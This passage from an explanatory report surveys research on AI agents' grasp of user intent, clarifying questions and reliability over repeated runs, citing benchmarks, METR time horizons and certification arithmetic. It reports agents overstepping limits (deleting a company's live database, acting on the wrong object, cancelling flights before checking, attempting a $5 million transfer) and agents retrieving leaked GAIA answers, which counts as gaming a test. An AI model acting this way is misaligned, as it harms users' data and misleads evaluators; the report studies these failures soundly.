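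Excessive caution is also hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. A model that recommends a vehicle for moving a lamp has learned that heavy objects need one, but it mistakenly applies that rule without accounting for the object's weight.

Common sense, as defined at the start, includes using everyday knowledge without being told to, so a model that needs a reminder still lacks part of it. In practice, users can only give the reminder if they have already noticed the problem, and then they probably don't need the model's advice.

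The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these text studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026. Both companies have since released more capable models, so the individual scores are out of date.

The explanation may be different for images, where a model first has to see what is there. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks that people solve intuitively. In 53% of the failures, the model misjudged something visible, such as size or the direction a person faces. In another 41%, it failed to infer something the picture implies but doesn't show, and in only 5% did it reason incorrectly about facts it had right. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so taking the majority answer from several models would often give the same wrong result.

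## Tests of whether models grasp what the user wants

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there, but anyone who thinks of that will answer "drive". Other requests leave out something only the user knows. "Clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files count as old, so a helper with excellent common sense could still delete the wrong ones. A model that has only been pre-trained may not even treat the sentence as a request.

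### From continuing text to following instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story requests, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. This reply is useless to the user, but it is a sensible prediction because writing exercises on web pages often appear in lists.

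To close the gap, OpenAI hired 40 contractors. It first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for another 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. It called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability, but pre-training had not made it the default. The final training run for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), compared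 with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. At these sizes, the failure to follow instructions was a design limit, because changing the training objective improved instruction-following more than increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold.

InstructGPT learned to match its contractors' preferences, which only approximate what a user wants. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several explanations without challenging the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that this kind of training also gives models little guidance on when to ask a clarifying question. A rater comparing two replies to one prompt can easily prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the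 answer rests on a guess.

### One request and three abilities

Suppose a firm's shared folder holds last month's temporary files, a draft contract replaced yesterday, and signed contracts from 2019. An employee tells an AI agent to clean up the old files.

The agent first has to infer the employee's intent, which is probably to reduce clutter, so the temporary files can go. The agent also has to notice that the request is ambiguous. "Old" could refer to age, which covers the signed contracts but not yesterday's draft, or it could mean "out of date", which covers the draft but not the contracts. Finally, the agent has to stop before it permanently deletes anything. It could remove the temporary files and ask about the rest.

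An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It might guess correctly nine times in ten but never notice when it is wrong, or it might mention that "old" is ambiguous and delete the contracts anyway.

Asking isn't always best. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, point out that each question interrupts somebody and holds up the work, so an ideal agent asks only when the information is worth more than that. In a simple version, where the reply settles the matter, the agent should ask if

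p · L > c

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the damage a wrong guess would do, and c is the cost of the question. If there is a 10% chance that the contracts matter and replacing them would take 20 hours, the expected loss is two hours, far more than a two-minute question. If the agent moves the files to a recoverable folder instead, a mistake costs perhaps five minutes. The expected loss is then 30 seconds, and the agent may as well go ahead.

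### Understanding the gist and building the wrong website

In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the first two abilities with simulated users who want a website but can't specify one. They rewrote each of 101 detailed specifications for four kinds of user: one who says very little, one who rambles, one who describes moods instead of features, and one who contradicts himself. Nine models each worked through the resulting 404 cases. At any point, a model could write code, inspect the site, submit it or ask the user a question.

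A grading model compared each agent's reasoning with the full specification and gave every model more than 3.90 out of 5 for grasping the intent. But fewer than 40% of any model's questions uncovered a hidden requirement, and seven of the nine models averaged fewer than one question per six tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 0.01 questions per task, or about four in the whole test. It also built the best sites, which met 38.8% of the requirements when weighted by difficulty.

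All nine models did best with the rambling user and worst with the one who said little. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, scored 53.7% with the rambling user and 26.5% with the other. The models were therefore much better at filtering out irrelevant talk than at making up for missing details.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models write extra code to compensate for missing requirements. This fits the result for GPT-4.1-mini, which asked the most questions and added unrequested elements to the smallest share of its sites, 23.5%, compared with 62.4% for Qwen3.6-Plus. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked hardly any questions and added such elements to only 27.7% of its sites, probably because it wrote very little code. Two models did better when given the full specifications but still missed requirements, so the low scores partly reflect weak web development.

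### Guessing which object the user meant

An agent that manages servers can destroy data by guessing wrong, whereas a wrong guess about a website wastes some time. In 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that provided a system car-rental businesses relied on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The computer environment and the correct action were the same for every version. The agents ran without asking for permission, and software compared the system before and after each run.

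Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the agent, by changing the wrong object or doing more than the task required. The abstract's higher figures, 55.8% to 67.8%, cover only runs in which the agent acted.

Vagueness about the target reduced accuracy the most. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. That share fell to 8.6% when the request used a phrase such as "the old one" that matched several objects, and 75.1% of actions affected a wrong object. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

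Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The similar rates alone prove little, because acting on a clear request is reasonable in both cases. But when the agents acted, they also chose the wrong object equally often in both settings, about 37% of the time, which suggests that they didn't check more carefully when more was at stake.

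DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in 1.7% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex program but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. DeepSeek-V4 had the highest share of fully correct runs, 36.8%, but also the highest share that crossed a boundary, so a test that counted only successes would rank it first despite those violations.

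### Holding back before the damage is done

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should, without rewarding excessive caution. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a faulty tool, which means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

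Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models on 263 pairs, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the cases that didn't.

In many failures, the agent didn't stop in time. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. In other tasks, the problem emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, but the agent continued. Three models tried to make a simulated bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account didn't contain enough money.

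As in the server tests, irreversible consequences didn't make the agents noticeably more careful. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases when the task would change something and in 61.8% when it only required a report.

### Missing goals, missing facts and missing rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares the effects of different kinds of gap. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

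Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimated how well the agents would have done if their questions had been answered. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request.

| Version of the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimate with questions answered |
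|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that isn't told the goal tends to get stuck, and the user notices. If it isn't told the constraints, it finishes the task as often as usual but breaks rules along the way, which is harder to spot. Answers to the agents' questions would have helped most when the goal was missing and hardly at all when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules nobody had mentioned.

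How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete versions with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Performance on complete requests was also a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna came first and second of five on the complete requests but fourth and fifth on the incomplete ones, and that order was the same in the estimates with answered questions.

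### Goals the user never mentioned

People also leave things out because they are mistaken about the situation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests models on 500 such problems from five domains, including stacking blocks and controlling planetary rovers. For example, a person might tell a robot to put block 5 on block 1 while also wanting block 3 on block 4. The model receives the true starting position, the starting position the person wrongly believes in, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It must then list everything the person wants.

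No model asked a question without being told to. This is only weak evidence that the models tend not to ask, because the prompt told them to name the goals immediately. A second set of prompts told them to ask first, with mixed results. In the blocks domain, the share of problems Gemma-4-26B got fully correct rose from 11–13% to 42–47%, depending on the prompt. In the rover domain, Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 43–52% to 32–37%.

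Part of the problem was the simulated person, another language model that sometimes simply listed the goals and sometimes made false statements. After the exchange, the models also more often added goals that the person didn't have. Asking therefore helps only if the reply is accurate and the model interprets it correctly. Many real users would struggle to explain their own mistaken beliefs.

### Whether the tests punish reasonable guesses

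InteractWeb-Bench counts unrequested elements as errors, even though a good web designer adds opening hours to a bakery's site without being told to. It leaves these errors out of the completion score. The zero in the last row of the AM-Bench table is open to a similar objection, because agents had to obey rules that nobody had given them. A careful worker might follow some of those rules anyway, such as leaving protected credentials alone, but the score doesn't distinguish these from rules that an agent couldn't have guessed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their software accepts only one safe action per task and may occasionally reject a defensible alternative. In the study of hidden goals, the person's plan can fit several sets of goals, so even a perfect reasoner might have to ask.

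Pu and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing which gaps matter to agents. They removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete fully or mostly, and ran each new version several times. They counted a gap as harmless if the agents always succeeded, and as one that mattered if results varied or every attempt failed. They discarded versions that had become a different but valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Of the 285 versions they kept, 70 had harmless gaps, 94 gave varying results and 121 made the agents fail every time. They chose these proportions deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how common each kind is in real requests.

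The researchers then let the agents ask a simulated user questions. In one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete request. When two pieces of information were missing, it succeeded on 38.7% of requests without asking and 80.6% when it could ask. This is good evidence that the missing information caused much of the failure and that asking could recover it. Replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents confidently assumed which file was meant.

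The objection therefore makes the absolute failure rates of some tests less convincing, especially the zero in AM-Bench. But it is still a mistake for an agent to cancel a flight before reading the instructions for the new one, or to delete one of several matching objects without checking which one the user meant.

### Training models to ask

Post-training can also reward good clarifying questions directly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) introduced a method called CIGAsk in September and tested it on questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" resolves the ambiguity, whereas "Could you provide more context?" only gets the user to repeat the request.

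To reward the second kind of question, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate

information gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log p(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or 0.69. The model receives 0.3 times this amount on top of the score for its final answer. To teach it when to ask, the reward also adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

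The table shows what each part contributes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer score measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when the request is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits questions | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on demonstrations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
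| Reinforcement learning on answers alone | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Answers and information gain | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answers and reward for when to ask | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Roughly three in five of the model's questions would be needless, even though it asks about only 26% of clear requests, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification in only 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, and it answered about as well as before the training.

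Needless questions can also make the necessary ones less effective. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. People who approve nearly every request may well approve one that would delete the wrong folder.

Deng and colleagues used a similar reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the agent's success rate, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 and raised the rate to 17.8%. The gain is small, and the agent still failed more than four fifths of the tasks. When they instead rewarded questions that a grading model rated highly, success fell to 13.2%, so highly rated questions don't necessarily help the agent. *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether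 to ask in 84% of cases overall.

A prompt can supply part of the skill of knowing when to ask for clarification. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent rate two things at every step: its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks a question if the second rating passes a threshold. For example, it has reason to ask when a shopper wants "a shirt" without naming a size, but a long list of similar shirts only calls for a careful search. A single confidence score would mix these two kinds of uncertainty. Averaged over five models in a simulated household, the method improved a score that rewards needed questions and penalizes needless ones by 73% over a prompt that used a single confidence score. However, half the tasks in that test had incomplete requests, and a larger share of the agent's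 questions would be needless where most requests are clear.

### Whether the failure comes from scale or design

CIGAsk raised the rate at which a model asked about ambiguous requests from 9% to 87% by changing only its rewards. The model gained no parameters and still wrote one token at a time. Reluctance to ask therefore comes largely from training that rewards only answers, and developers can reduce it without abandoning next-token models. The same model also asked three times as often in one harness (the program that runs it) as in another, which supports this conclusion.

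Even with the right objective, model size affects how well a model tells ambiguous requests from clear ones. With the same method, a model with 3 billion parameters asked clarifying questions about 54% of ambiguous requests and 18% of clear ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. The larger model asked about 87% and 26%, a gap of 61 points.

Newer commercial models aren't reliably better at holding back. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, later Claude and Gemini models improved at it, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it as they got better at completing tasks. If restraint simply came with general ability, it should have improved along with task completion. But each new model also had different training data and post-training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

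The training experiments mostly used small models and simulated users who knew exactly what they wanted. CIGAsk also requires labels that mark which requests are ambiguous, and a wrong guess in its tests only produced a wrong answer about a table. A stronger test would be to train a leading model with the same rewards and then give it the server tasks, where "the old one" could refer to several databases and nobody can undo a deletion.

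## Measurements of reliability over repeated runs

Most of the test scores so far are averages over many tasks. Unlike these averages, running each task several times can distinguish a household robot that always misplaces the flour from one that errs at random.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose an insurer tests two agents on the same claims, and each handles 90% of them correctly. The steady agent always gets the same 10% wrong, the claims in foreign currencies, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of getting any claim wrong on each run. If the insurer runs every claim eight times, the steady agent is right all eight times on 90% of the claims, but the erratic agent on only 43% (0.9⁸).

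Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If an agent succeeds at task t with probability pₜ, and there are T tasks, then

pass^k = (1/T) · Σ pₜᵏ

For the erratic agent, pass^k shrinks as k grows, just as the chance of an error-free answer shrinks with length in LeCun's per-token formula. The similar-looking pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, reverses the ranking. With eight attempts, the steady agent still scores 90%, while the erratic agent scores almost 100%.

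The better agent for the insurer depends on the rest of its claims process. The steady agent's errors are all on foreign-currency claims, so once staff notice this, they can handle those claims themselves and prevent further errors. They can't do this with the erratic agent because its errors follow no such pattern. But if a program can recognise a wrong decision, a second attempt raises the erratic agent's accuracy to 99%, while the steady agent fails again. Neither remedy reverses a payment the agent has already made to the wrong person.

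Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, its average accuracy would be 50% and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight runs, would be about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average accuracy but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

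### Twelve measures on two benchmarks

After incidents such as an AI assistant deleting a company's live database, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields treat reliability. They took four dimensions from these fields and turned them into twelve measures:

- **Consistency** (four measures): whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
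- **Robustness** (three): whether accuracy holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the request.
- **Predictability** (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** (two): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent manages an airline's bookings while a simulated customer asks for changes. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

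Every agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the software always picked the most probable next token, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. In further runs, the researchers reworded the tasks, changed date formats and field names, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and GPT-4o searched the records for rule violations.

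Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did markedly worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

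Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### The corrected consistency score

If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the final version of the study scores the consistency of its outcomes as

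consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and averages this over all tasks. The preprint used a different formula, which contained an error.

| Successes in five runs | Score in the preprint | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains the error. The preprint divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the variance with a formula for estimating a larger population's variance from a sample, which makes the figure 25% too high for five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The software raised negative scores to zero, so an agent that failed once in five runs got the same consistency score as one that failed every other time.

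The insurer's erratic agent would have averaged 0.59 under the old formula, compared with 0.71 under the new one. The new score is still slightly too high when there are only five runs. An agent whose result on each run is a coin toss averages 0.2, because some of its tasks split four to one or five to zero by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues also found three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. A folder the agent could open contained them, the names of attached files revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to one of these copies. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the best-known copies. An agent that looks up answers can appear both accurate and consistent, so the leaks could have distorted either trend. The main finding still held after they made these fixes and added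 newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

### Knowing which tasks will fail

The calibration of agents' stated confidence has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help users decide which tasks to check.

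That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as

P(confidence in a random success > confidence in a random failure)

A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Suppose an agent is 80% accurate, and the insurer has people review the 20% of cases in which it is least confident. They catch every error if the score is 1, but only a fifth of the errors if it is 0.5. In the second case, the agent is still wrong in 20% of the cases they don't review.

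On GAIA, most agents could tell their successes from their failures modestly well, but newer models were no better at this, and some were worse. On τ-bench, newer models had improved from a very low level. For most agents, setting aside low-confidence cases raised accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These estimates are rough because an accurate agent fails only a few of the 26 tasks.

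The agents rated their own confidence when given a simple prompt, the method available to most users. Reading confidence from a model's token probabilities or internal activity might work better, but developers of leading models rarely give outsiders that access. Poor discrimination may also help explain why agents often fail to stop and ask, because confidence that is the same whether an agent is right or wrong gives it little indication of when to ask.

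### How closely reliability follows accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The tracker's table gives these results, averaged over the two benchmarks, for five of the 15 agents.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
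| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

More accurate agents are usually more reliable. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability scores is 0.92, and an extra ten percentage points of accuracy is associated with about 0.026 more reliability. Reliability scores therefore rose more slowly than accuracy scores, but the two are on different scales, so there is no basis for treating a gain of 0.1 in each as equivalent.

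Some of the correlation is built into the measures, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs can't have an outcome consistency below (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81. Predictability has a similar floor. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always states its average success rate does nothing to distinguish its successes from its failures, yet it scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.95 if it is 95%.

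The scores contain some information that accuracy lacks, as the two agents with accuracy near 50% show. The agent with 50.3% accuracy is much less consistent in its outcomes than the other, but it scores higher overall because it is more robust and its confidence is better calibrated. This ranking would be misleading for a task where every customer must get the same decision.

The overall score also isn't a failure rate, so a score of 0.999 wouldn't mean one failure in a thousand. The agent in the last row fails five out of six tasks, yet its reliability is 0.69 and its outcomes are highly consistent, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

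Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan instead set an accuracy requirement in *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint. They think unpredictable failures would stop being an issue for autonomous high-stakes work at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. At those levels, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make between one error a day and one every 100 days. They doubt that language-model agents are on course for this, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, even though a straight line through the agents' reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years.

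### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons are another way to see how much a stricter standard lowers an agent's measured performance. METR has people with relevant expertise complete a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate on a task from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

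METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. An operator who wants success four times in five instead of every other time therefore has to give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long.

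In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 14. These estimates are uncertain, so they are weak evidence that the gap is widening. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Too few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

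METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which suggests that the 80% horizon lags by a delay more than by a growing gap. If horizons double every four months, GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 between the two horizons amounts to a delay of about ten months. Models would then complete a task 80% of the time about ten months after a new model completed it half the time.

High-stakes work needs a success rate far above 80%. For GPT-5, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. This figure is an extrapolation that shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

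*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human completion times, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would probably shift the 50% and 80% horizons together, leaving their ratio roughly the same.

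The shape of the curve is a bigger problem for the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely more difficult for the AI systems. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small change in its success rate can move the estimate by many minutes.

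METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some abilities but were weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. A time horizon measured on programs that software can check is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would succeed at a task like choosing a treatment plan.

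### How many trials a failure rate requires

Rabanser and colleagues cite US guidance under which aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 99% success rate falls far short of that, though the success rate counts failures per task, including harmless ones, while the aviation standard counts only catastrophic failures per flight hour.

Even an agent that met such a target would be hard to certify by testing, because n trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 3/n. This rule holds because an agent that fails with probability p on each independent trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

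(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 | 29 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Fewer than 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

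Three billion hours is roughly 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Aircraft engineers therefore can't rely on testing alone. They also work out how parts can fail and how those failures combine, and aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Nobody can yet analyse a large neural network this way, which supports Worden's argument about certification.

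An agent also needs a true failure rate well below the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one in 10,000, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and so missing certification at one in 1,000. Testers who want to allow one failure need about 4,700 trials instead.

Repeating a task adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, and 130 successes would put the failure rate below 2.3% if the trials were independent. But if the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the extra runs add nothing, and the results only put the failure rate below about 11%. It is also hard to sample trials that represent real use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical definition of reliability assumes a known range of demands and operating conditions, which an agent facing arbitrary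 requests and web pages doesn't have.

Safeguards that fail independently can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in one case out of 1,000, and a separate check misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If their failures are independent, together they let through one dangerous error per million cases. Testers would need about three million trials to support that rate by testing the combined system directly, but only about 3,000 to support the rate for each part, though the trials of the check require 3,000 dangerous errors. A second language model is a doubtful choice for the check because different models often make the same mistakes.

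### Certifying a model that changes every few months

Suppose a hospital wants to show that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 discharge summaries. It would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each one, that is 500 hours of work, or about three months for one person. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the next model might come out before the doctor finished. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about three months for 100 doctors.

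Reliability results for an old model may not hold for a new one. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by four of the study's researchers and a colleague, warns that newer models aren't always more reliable and that an update can change reliability without changing accuracy. It recommends setting minimum scores before deployment and retesting at regular intervals. It also calls for retesting when the prompt or harness changes, even if the model stays the same, because either change can affect how an agent behaves.

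Automatic checking could greatly reduce the cost, but only for work with a clear right answer, such as the final state of a booking database. For discharge summaries, the hospital would need another model to judge the summaries, and doctors would first have to measure how many serious errors that model misses.

The hospital could also keep the tested version and ignore new releases. Its evidence would then stay valid as long as the patients, record formats and instructions resembled those in the test. But it would miss any improvements in later models, including fixes for errors that the test was too small to reveal.

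The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent replaces and who reviews its work. If doctors now make a serious error in one summary out of 200, an agent with a proven rate below one in 1,000 would be an improvement, even if it fell far short of aviation's standard. If a doctor reads every draft, the agent can be even less reliable, provided the doctor keeps reading carefully after hundreds of drafts without an error.

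## Evidence from high-stakes use

Hospitals, courts, taxi companies and armies already use learned models, so some evidence about their reliability comes from practice. How much it can establish depends on how people collected it. A randomised trial assigns AI help by chance, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to that help. A comparison of driverless cars with human drivers gives a crash rate for each, but the two may drive in different conditions. A list of court cases shows that a failure happens but not how often. A single incident can show how a failure happened if somebody kept a full record.

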